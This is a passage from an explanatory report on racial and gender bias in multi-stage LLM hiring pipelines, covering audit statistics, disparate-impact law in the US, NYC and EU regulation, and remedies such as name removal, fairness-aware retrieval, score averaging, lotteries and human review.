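| Both | 500 of 1,000 | 525 of 1,000 | 0.95 |

This is arithmetic, so it also applies to language models. A pipeline behaves differently from job to job because the advertisement, the competition and often the cut-off change. An average across jobs can hide a gap in one of them, just as an average across applicants can hide symmetric instability.

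Testing hundreds of positions creates the opposite risk, since some will look biased by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* to limit these false alarms. Each position has a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap in selection rates at least as large as the observed one if the groups' true rates were equal. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one, at rank *i*, that is no larger than 0.05 × *i*/*m*, and flags every result up to that rank as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5% or less.

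The correction reduced the number of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82, and against Hispanic applicants from 46 to about six. The researchers point out that the uncorrected results may still matter to a regulator, which can choose to investigate a single employer.

The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions, out of 1,746, that had enough data to test for Black applicants. The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. That minimum is low. If 50% of one group and 40% of another pass, each group needs about 190 people before the gap is statistically significant. A position with no significant result may therefore have had too few applicants to detect a gap.

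About 60% of applicants had no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made them undercount adverse impact. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the effect on the percentages is harder to predict, because people who report their race may differ from those who don't.

Pymetrics also tries to remove bias from each model before an employer uses it, but the findings show that results were not reliably even once the models were in use. One possible reason is that job applicants differ from the people in the data used to build and check the model.

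### The same person, rejected again

The data follow applicants across employers, so they also provide evidence on whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if every decision were independent, the figure would be about 3% (0.418⁴). Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none.

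Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to employers' shared reliance on one vendor. They compare their results with a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, in which repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if employers had decided independently. But Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so a weak applicant may be rejected everywhere for good reason. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor.

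The mechanism is still plausible, because Pymetrics reused applicants' game results for up to 330 days. A recruitment platform could reuse a summary in the same way, and one weak phrase would then affect Keisha's chances at one job after another. To detect this, an audit must track the same application across several advertisements.

### One stage or the final result?

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both intentional discrimination and *disparate impact*, where a neutral practice disproportionately excludes a group and the employer can't justify it as related to the job.

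The leading case on selection in stages is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A state agency required employees to pass a written exam before it would consider them for permanent supervisor posts. Black candidates passed much less often than White candidates. Among those who passed, the agency then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the White candidates, and argued that the final result cleared it of discrimination.

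| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black-to-White ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who took the exam | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The Court rejected this "bottom-line" defence by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects individual employees, so promoting other Black candidates did not help those the exam had excluded. The agency would have to show that the exam measured skills the job required.

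The ruling applies well to a retrieval stage. If retrieval drops Black applicants disproportionately, a later stage that favours those who remain is no defence. The ruling applies less well to a summariser, because the exam in that case was a pass-or-fail barrier and a summariser doesn't exclude anyone. An applicant could instead try to challenge the summary and the score together.

Under Title VII, in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices*, someone claiming disparate impact normally has to show which particular practice caused it, but a court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. A test with all four combinations of names could help either side. If most of the gap comes from the summary's wording, the applicant has identified the practice. If most of it comes from the interaction between the stages, neither stage produces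 that part alone, which is a reason to treat them as one practice.

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, the 1978 federal guidelines behind the 0.8 benchmark, begin with the final result instead. If the total selection process has an adverse impact, the employer should check its individual components (*29 CFR § 1607.4*, 2024). If it doesn't, federal agencies usually neither expect the employer to check the components nor take action over any one of them (*41 CFR § 60-3.4*, 2013, the parallel text for government contractors).

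*Appearance of Justice and the Bottom Line Defense* (Lasker, 1990) reports that most federal courts that had considered the bottom-line defence before *Teal* accepted it. After *Teal*, the guidelines' approach remained an enforcement policy. An employer that checks only its final hiring rates may therefore satisfy the agencies and still lose a lawsuit brought by an applicant who was rejected at an early stage.

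### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal enforcement has since changed much more. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that liability based on outcomes alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. It would limit disparate-impact liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

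The opinion sets three conditions that would make a case against a pipeline difficult:

- The employer needs to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. A summariser that saves recruiters time would probably qualify.
- The applicant must prove that the challenged practice caused the disparity, and not some other practice of the employer's.
- The applicant must identify an alternative that works equally well and causes less disparity.

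The second condition is the hardest for outsiders to meet, because usually only the employer or its vendor can run each stage separately. The third could be easier to meet if, for example, removing names from the scorer's input narrowed the gap without making the scores less accurate.

Former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, dispute the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as compatible. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

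The opinion doesn't change Title VII or overrule *Teal*. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which has stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints. Applicants can still file their own lawsuits against employers, and state and local laws still apply.

The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. As of early December, the agency appears not to have issued it. The rule would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines, but OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to them from its own hiring rules.

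These changes may make name swaps more important as evidence. An impact ratio shows that groups fare differently, while a name swap can show that a particular applicant would have passed under another name. That is closer to showing intentional discrimination, which Title VII bans when an employer acts "because of" a person's race or sex. The Office of Legal Counsel reads those words as requiring that the result would have been different if the person's race or sex had been different. But such claims also normally depend on the employer's intent, and it is unclear how a court would apply that requirement when a model responded to a name and no person meant it to.

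### Is a summary "simplified output"?

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bans employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the results are public. The law covers software that issues "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, if the output substantially assists or replaces human judgment.

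Keisha's score is clearly simplified output, but her summary is harder to classify. The city's rules describe simplified output as a prediction or classification, and exclude tools that only translate or transcribe existing text. A summariser does more than transcribe because it selects what to include, but the three factual sentences in Keisha's summary aren't predictions or classifications. The fourth sentence, on how well her experience suits the job, is much closer to a recommendation. An employer could reasonably conclude that the law doesn't cover a factual summary, but that conclusion is riskier if the summary ends by assessing the candidate's suitability.

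Under the city's rules, the law applies to a covered type of tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who says that recruiters treat the summary as one of several equal factors would fall outside the law. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found the law has had limited effect because employers decide for themselves whether it applies.

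The required audit would also reveal little about a summariser, because it compares selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity, and a summariser neither selects nor scores applicants. An audit of the scoring model that used real applicants' scores would detect a group gap that began in the summaries, but would not show where it began. The required audit would miss symmetric instability because it doesn't require name swaps or reruns.

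The audit's measure for scores can also understate the gap at a strict cut-off. Auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. A small difference in scores between groups lowers the impact ratio less at the median than at a higher cut-off. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

Vendors can make the audit result look better by pooling data. City guidance lets a vendor give an auditor historical data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the guidance doesn't address the difference between pooled and position-level ratios. They recommend that auditors measure each position separately.

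### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies software by its intended use. Annex III lists uses that are normally high-risk, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight.

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. One way to qualify is to perform only a preparatory task for an assessment. Examples in the Act's preamble include indexing, searching, text processing and translating documents, on the reasoning that such tools have very little influence on the later assessment.

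It is doubtful that a summariser qualifies for this exemption, although it looks like a natural candidate. In the experiments by Nghiem and colleagues, the scoring model saw only the summary, and in the four-combination example most of the gap disappears if the summariser never sees Keisha's name. A provider would have to show that its summaries don't materially influence the outcome, which is difficult if a scorer or a recruiter never sees the original.

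The exemption doesn't apply to a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work or health. A model that scores Keisha's suitability for a job is almost certainly profiling her, and a summariser that adds a sentence on how well she suits the job probably is too. There is a better argument that a summariser that only condenses her work history isn't profiling her, though choosing which facts are relevant to a job already involves some evaluation.

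The result may depend on how the vendor sells the software, even if the applicant's experience is identical. If one company sells the whole pipeline as a recruitment system, regulators would have reason to assess all of it, including the summariser. But if an employer buys a general summariser and connects it to another company's scorer, the summariser's provider can say that it offers only a preparatory tool.

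None of these duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the start date for systems listed in Annex III from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

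The same amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This matters most for audits of real outcomes, which require data on applicants' race or other sensitive details. Name-swap tests don't require this data because the tester chooses the names.

The Act also lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, which could include some social care. When a tool condenses case notes for a care manager, a summary that calls a woman "independent and able to maintain her personal care" may count as profiling because it evaluates her health and abilities, even though a provider might describe the tool as preparatory. The English councils that use such tools are outside the EU, so the Act would not decide the question for them.

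## What reduces bias across a pipeline?

Hiding an applicant's identity before a model scores the application is the remedy with the most evidence, but hobbies, languages and wording can still reveal the person's group. Researchers have tested most other remedies only on a single stage or outside hiring, and a few are supported only by what we know about the causes of bias. Any remedy can also fail at a later stage, because it changes what that stage receives.

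### Removing names before the first model

Deleting the name, title and pronouns from Keisha's résumé takes little work, but the employer has to do it before retrieval. By the summary stage, retrieval has already eliminated 350 applicants, and names may have affected which ones.

A résumé with the name removed can still contain clues to the applicant's gender. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, the name, title and pronouns explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap between salary estimates for men and women, in the cases where they had a detectable effect. Descriptions such as "decisive" and "empathetic" explained the rest, so deleting names would not have removed that part. The researchers added those descriptions deliberately, and real applicants' wording may differ less by gender.

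Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on résumés without names. They collected 100 job advertisements in Singapore and had a language model write one résumé for each. They then made 40 versions of each résumé by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, such as mosque volunteering or a robotics club, that suggested the candidate was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. A 41st version left these details out, making 4,100 résumés in all. All 41 versions had the same work history and qualifications.

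In one test, the models compared each marked résumé with the version that lacked the section, and could declare a tie. In the other, they scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group had a résumé with the top score for the job. The researchers ran each test both with and without asking for a short rationale before the answer.

| Average across 18 models | No rationale | Rationale first |
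|---|---|---|
| Comparison: gap between the best and worst groups' win rates | 6.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Comparison: distance of the average win rate from 50% | 10 points | 11 points |
| Scoring: gap between groups in how often they had a top score | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |
| Scoring: share of jobs in which the average group had a top score | 30% | 24% |

Chance accounts for some of these gaps, since the largest of eight groups' results will always exceed the smallest. But the models broadly agreed on the order. The résumés that most often came first were those suggesting Chinese men. Those suggesting Indian candidates did worst in the comparisons, and those suggesting Malay women did worst in the scoring.

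The last row of the table mostly reflects a different problem, instability that affected every group, along with a smaller bias between groups. If the models had ignored the added section, every group would have had a top score for every job. Instead, the average group had one for only 30% of jobs, while the gap between groups was about 6 points.

Asking for a rationale made all four averages worse, but some models improved, and none of the four statistical tests of direction was significant. The results show that asking for a rationale does not reliably reduce bias, but they are weak evidence that it generally increases bias.

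Tan and colleagues also removed the clues step by step for one model, Gemini 3 Flash. It could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone, but it inferred gender mainly from activities and hobbies. An employer could easily delete a list of languages, so in *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how much the remaining clues reveal. They gave 620 Australian résumés the same language entry and varied only the community activities and interests. Nine open models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. Their accuracy was 100% with the most obvious clues and ranged from 9% to 69% with the faintest.

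Yet the scores hardly moved, with any common difference between minority and Anglo versions below 0.13 points out of 100. A model can evidently identify someone's background without lowering their score. Part of the disagreement may come from the top-score measure that Tan and colleagues used, which, like a strict shortlist, treats a résumé one point below the top the same as one twenty points below.

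Bias also depends on the design of the next stage. When Chen and Xiao forced the models to choose between candidates, the ratio of selection rates relative to an Anglo candidate was 0.39. This apparent bias disappeared when the models could call a tie. An employer could therefore delete the same details and get very different results depending on whether ties are allowed.

Deleting every activity and hobby would remove more clues, but also evidence of ability, such as running a volunteer team. An employer that trains its own scorer has other options. In *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025), Peña, Fierrez and colleagues tested two methods on artificial profiles whose training scores contained a gender bias. One deletes words that influence the score but have little to do with the job, then retrains the model. The other trains a small model to guess gender from the scorer's internal numbers, while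 training the scorer to make that guess fail. They report that their approach stopped the scorers from learning the bias. Employers that rent a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way.

### Changing what retrieval returns

Retrieval can also correct for bias by choosing a different mix of documents. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the straight-line equation of Kim and colleagues from one retrieved document to several:

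$$R_b = \sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p E_b^p + b$$

R_b is the bias of the answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. E_b^p is the average bias of the documents in position p, w_p is how strongly that position affects the answer, and b covers everything else, including the model's own bias. The researchers estimated the weights by giving each model known mixtures of documents and recording how its answers shifted. The weights differed between models. For example, Llama's answers depended most on the documents at the top of the list.

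Their method, FARO, then picks the most relevant documents that keep the predicted bias between −0.1 and 0.1. They tested it on four models with two, three or five documents per question, using questions about politics and gender like those in the earlier work. The table shows some of the results. Negative numbers mean a liberal or male bias, and a relevance of 1 means the method kept the most relevant documents available.

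| Model and task | Documents | Bias before | Bias after | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, gender | 2 | −0.80 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1, politics | 2 | −0.26 | −0.04 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5, politics | 2 | −0.38 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2, politics | 2 | −0.15 | −0.16 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2, gender | 5 | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.97 |

The actual bias was within the target in 17 of the 24 combinations of model, task and number of documents. Qwen's answers on politics overshot and became conservative. For Gemma, the equation wrongly predicted that the ordinary political documents were already balanced enough, so the method made no change. Gemma also refused to answer about half of the gender questions under ordinary retrieval, and because a refusal counts as zero bias, its figures are harder to interpret.

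This approach doesn't transfer directly to hiring. Zhao and colleagues retrieve documents to inform an answer, so leaving one out harms nobody, but a recruiter who leaves out a résumé excludes an applicant. Balancing a list of résumés would mean recording everyone's group and replacing some applicants with lower-ranked ones from another group, which would be hard to reconcile with Title VII's ban on treating people differently by race or sex.

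A simpler option is to keep more résumés. If retrieval passes on 100 applicants instead of 50, a slight change in similarity is much less likely to exclude Keisha, who came 31st. In the tests by Seshadri and colleagues, a name change excluded almost half of the top five but a much smaller share of the top 100. However, keeping 100 résumés gives the later stages twice as many to process and leaves more of the rejections to the scorer.

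### Keeping the summary to facts

An employer can restrict the summariser to filling in fixed fields, such as "years in logistics: 11" and "safety certificate: yes". In social care, a field such as "can climb stairs: no" prevents the summariser from writing "finds the stairs difficult" instead. Fields are also easy to test, because the employer can change the candidate's name, run the extraction again and check whether every entry is identical. This doesn't require a scoring model to judge how much a change of wording matters.

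Fields lose important information when the form has no place for it. A form with a field for certificates but none for supervising people would omit Keisha's 24-person night shift, and later stages would have no record of it. This could hurt people with unusual careers most, even if the extraction is perfectly consistent.

Another option is to keep the summary in prose but forbid any sentence that judges the applicant. The experiment by Nghiem and colleagues indirectly supports this. Scores varied most across names when the scoring model saw only the evaluative sentence, but the researchers never had a model score the three factual sentences alone. The factual wording also changed with the name, so removing the evaluative sentence might still leave a good deal of variation in the scores. The scoring model also still has to judge the applicant, and may supply the missing evaluation itself.

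Nghiem and colleagues suggest having a validated extractor produce the facts and a separate step write the evaluation under rules about style. If the writing step receives only the extracted facts, and those facts are identical for Keisha and Claire, the name can't affect the evaluation, and any remaining difference is random. This works better when the extractor outputs fields rather than sentences, because free prose seldom comes out identical twice.

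The summariser could instead quote the résumé. Software can check that each quotation appears in the source, which prevents the model from turning "supervised a night shift" into "supported night-shift operations". But the model still chooses which lines to quote, and the quotations keep the applicant's own style. They may also include clues that a paraphrase would have left out, such as the name of a women's engineering society.

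The joined experiments by Veldanda and colleagues, Huijzer and Chen, and Nghiem and colleagues didn't compare fields, fact-only prose or quotation with an ordinary summary, so recommending these designs is a sensible inference from the evidence. The closest result comes from Huijzer and Chen, whose masked summaries left almost no average group bias. That supports hiding identity from the scorer.

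### Scoring more than once

The scorer can also read the original résumé, which recovers the certificate and removes the effect of the summariser's wording. But this exposes the scorer to every clue about the applicant's group in the document. GPT-4o-mini showed small average gaps between groups when it read résumés, and almost none when it read only the evaluative sentence of a summary. An employer that does this should at least delete the name first.

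Averaging makes the final score independent of the applicant's name even if the models react to names. Suppose the pipeline replaces Keisha's name with each of eight standard names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. It summarises and scores every version, and the scores are 6, 7, 7, 8, 7, 6, 8 and 8:

$$\frac{6+7+7+8+7+6+8+8}{8} = \frac{57}{8} \approx 7.1$$

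Keisha scored 6 under her own name, below the cut-off of 7, but her average across the eight versions meets it. Claire Barnes has the same résumé, so she would be scored on the same eight versions and get the same average, apart from random variation.

Summarising and scoring 50 retrieved applicants once takes 100 model calls. Doing this with eight names for each applicant takes 800. The employer could instead average scores only for applicants who first scored 6 or 7. If there are 15 of them, that adds 240 calls to the original 100, for a total of 340. But an applicant whose name had lowered her score to 5 would be left out of the averaging.

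Deleting the name would also stop it from affecting the score, and takes only two calls per applicant, so averaging needs some other benefit to be worth the extra expense. If one run has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, averaging eight independent runs reduces it to about 0.28, with or without a name on the résumé. The stronger argument for averaging is that a model might assume a particular kind of person when the name is missing, in which case an average over several groups would be fairer. This depends on the model, and an employer could check it by comparing the two methods.

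Averages can also cause problems when the shortlist is drawn up. Whole-number scores produce many ties, whereas averages of 7.1 and 7.0 appear to separate two applicants who differ by less than the noise. If software ranks applicants by these averages, these differences determine who gets the last place on the shortlist. The recruiter also has eight summaries of Keisha and may read whichever one the software displays.

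A cheaper check is to rerun each application and flag it if the results differ. In the study by Nghiem and colleagues, this kind of check caught most of the name-sensitive cases, but it used eight reruns per application. An employer that reran each summary, such as Keisha's, only once would probably miss more of these cases.

Reruns also can't reveal a stable bias, because they only detect scores that vary. If the name Keisha lowers the score by a point every time, every rerun gives the same lowered score and nothing gets flagged. The employer still needs name swaps to find that bias.

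### Settling close cases

A second predictor can help if it makes different mistakes from the scorer. Suppose the scorer wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants in group A and 20% in group B. The second predictor wrongly rejects 10% in each group, and its errors are independent of the scorer's. The pipeline accepts or rejects applicants when the two agree and sends the rest to a recruiter.

The two predictors agree in rejecting 1% of qualified applicants in A and 2% in B, and they disagree about another 18% in A and 26% in B. If the recruiter wrongly rejects 30% of the disputed applicants in both groups, the pipeline rejects 6.4% of qualified applicants in A and 9.8% in B. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 3.4. Some of it remains even though the recruiter treats the groups alike, because a larger share of B's qualified applicants depends on the recruiter's decision.

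The benefit shrinks if both predictors read the same summary, because neither can give credit for a certificate the summary omits. In the exam-prediction pipeline that Wu and colleagues tested, a biased judge agent had almost no effect alone but a large effect when biased predictions created more disputes for it to settle.

Employers can also draw lots among applicants whose scores are too close to separate. They accept those clearly above the cut-off, reject those clearly below it and give everyone in between the same chance. If Keisha's 6 and Claire's 7 both fall in the middle band, the one-point difference no longer affects their chances.

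A lottery reduces the effect of a small gap between groups' average scores but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the averages are 7.0 for group A and 6.7 for group B. A hard cut-off at 8 admits about 25% of A and 19% of B, an impact ratio of 0.76. If the employer instead admits everyone above 9 and gives those between 7 and 9 a 39% chance, it still admits about 25% of A but now admits 20% of B, which raises the ratio to 0.81.

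The lottery does little harm to the quality of selection if score differences within the band are mostly noise, but if the scores are accurate, it picks some weaker applicants over stronger ones. It also creates new cutoffs, because someone just below 7 has no chance. Making the chance rise gradually with the score avoids this. None of these versions helps applicants whom retrieval dropped or whose scores fell below the band.

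### Adding a human reviewer

Regulations most often rely on human review to reduce bias, but the evidence for it is discouraging. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people in the US screen applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants, two White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

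Each participant completed one round without recommendations and three with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Severe bias meant recommending both applicants from one side of the comparison and neither from the other. Moderate bias was either based on tests of real embedding models or set in the opposite direction to the one those models favoured. After exclusions, the analysis covered 1,526 rounds.

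Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who didn't choose the unqualified applicant chose two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often they chose both White applicants for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | AI favoured White applicants | People favoured White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
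| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

With moderate bias, people matched the model almost exactly. With severe bias, they followed it about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status ones. When participants favoured White applicants 90% of the time, they selected about 95% of the White applicants and 55% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. That is less extreme than the recommendations, but participants had to pick a third applicant, so the difference doesn't show that they noticed the bias and corrected it.

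Scepticism about the AI offered little protection. When it recommended only non-White applicants for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants. Hiring experience didn't measurably change how people responded, though few participants were likely to be professional recruiters.

Participants arguably acted reasonably in using the recommendation to break a tie, since the four main applicants were equally qualified. The experiment doesn't show that people would follow a model in choosing someone clearly worse. But when applicants are nearly tied, a small bias is enough to decide who gets through. Each participant also saw only a few rounds, so they may have missed a pattern that would be obvious across 1,000 decisions.

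Some participants took an implicit association test before screening, which measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status. Taking the test first seemed to raise the selection of applicants who went against the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, an article about the experiment, concludes that policies requiring a human in the loop are not enough.

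The timing of a human review may matter more than whether one happens. People chose almost evenly for high-status jobs before they saw any recommendation, so it may help to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the model's score. They would also need the original résumé, since a summary can influence them even without a score. A reviewer who receives only the shortlist can't help a candidate who was left off it, such as Keisha.

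### When a repair makes the result worse

Removing bias from one stage can increase the final bias if it had been offsetting bias from another. Suppose the summariser's wording lowers scores for Keisha-type names by 0.3 points, while the scorer, which also receives the name, raises them by 0.3, so the final scores are even. An auditor then finds the scorer's bias, and the employer hides the name from that model alone. Nothing now offsets the summariser's penalty, so it affects the shortlist. With the same bell curves and cut-off as in the lottery example, the impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.76.

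Such an offset is plausible because Gao and colleagues found that several of the recent scoring models they tested slightly favoured Black names. Deleting the name before the first stage avoids the problem in this example because it removes both effects.

In retrieval experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Llama without documents had a strong liberal bias on politics (−0.72) and almost no gender bias (−0.07). Adding one document from the ordinary retriever reduced the political bias to −0.30 but increased the gender bias to −0.80. An employer that judged a stage by its effect on one characteristic could therefore greatly increase bias on another.

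Combining several repairs doesn't guarantee a better result. *Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) tested nine repairs and 50 combinations of them on four datasets, covering income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing. Its pipeline covered the steps in building one simple statistical model, and each repair changed the model's training data, its training or its final decisions. Across the fairness measures, two repairs beat one more often than not, but a single repair did better in 44% of comparisons. Three repairs did no better than two overall, and they made the predictions less accurate in 75% of comparisons.

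How well the components worked together mattered as much as how many there were. The combination that appeared most often among the ten best differed only in its last component from the one that appeared most often among the ten worst. In the better combination, that component changes decisions near the cut-off to accept people from the disadvantaged group and reject people from the advantaged one, which in hiring would again mean deciding by group.

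Some repairs also narrowed the gap between groups while making errors more common. On the income data, Ghai and colleagues found 13 repairs or combinations of repairs that narrowed the difference between men and women in how often the model wrongly classed high earners as low earners. In ten of the 13, that error became more common for men, for women or for both. A hiring pipeline could likewise become more equal by rejecting more qualified people, so an employer has to track each group's error rate as well as the difference between the rates.
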